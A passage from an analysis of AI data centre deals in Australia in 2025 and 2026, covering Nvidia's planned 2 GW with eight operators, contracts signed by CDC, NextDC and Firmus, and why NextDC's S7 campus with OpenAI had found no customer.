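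Nvidia's September plan is much larger but less firm. Eight Australian operators, including NextDC, Firmus, IREN and AirTrunk, are committing land and power for up to 2 GW of Nvidia systems by 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of Nvidia's release names no customer that has agreed to pay for the capacity, though the site describes the plan as demand turning into multi-year orders.

The date is also hard to believe. CDC said its 555 MW was about 40 per cent of the data centre capacity operating in Australia in 2025, which implies a national total of about 1.4 GW. The eight operators would have to add more than that in little over a year. They may mean only that they will have land and power ready by then. Six weeks after the announcement, NextDC paused its projects that had no customers.

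| Deal | Date | Size | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmus in Melbourne | March 2026 | About 18,400 GPUs | Signed contract |
| NextDC at S4 | April 2026 | 250 MW | Signed contract |
| CDC | May 2026 | 555 MW | Signed contract |
| NextDC and OpenAI at S7 | December 2025 | 550 MW planned | MoU |
| Nvidia and eight operators | September 2026 | Up to 2 GW | Stated plan |

NextDC added about 495 MW of contracts in the year to July 2026, including S4. Together with CDC's contracts, that makes about 1,050 MW, equal to three-quarters of the data centre capacity operating in Australia in 2025. Some of NextDC's contracted capacity may be in Kuala Lumpur. The total excludes Firmus, a neocloud, because neoclouds often rent data halls from other operators and the same megawatts could be counted twice.

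With that much capacity sold, weak demand can't explain why S7 had no customer by mid-2026. The largest buyers had strong credit and chose campuses closer to opening. They may now have most of the Australian capacity they want until 2029, which would leave fewer potential customers for S7.

Demand may also have weakened since these contracts were signed. They all date from before October, when investors began to turn against companies that build AI data centres. But NextDC blamed its October cuts on the delay at M3.

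OpenAI's interest in Sydney is harder to judge. In August and September 2026 it was willing to make long commitments elsewhere, including one with an Australian company, but announced nothing for S7. This makes it somewhat more likely that the site, the price or OpenAI's credit was part of the problem.
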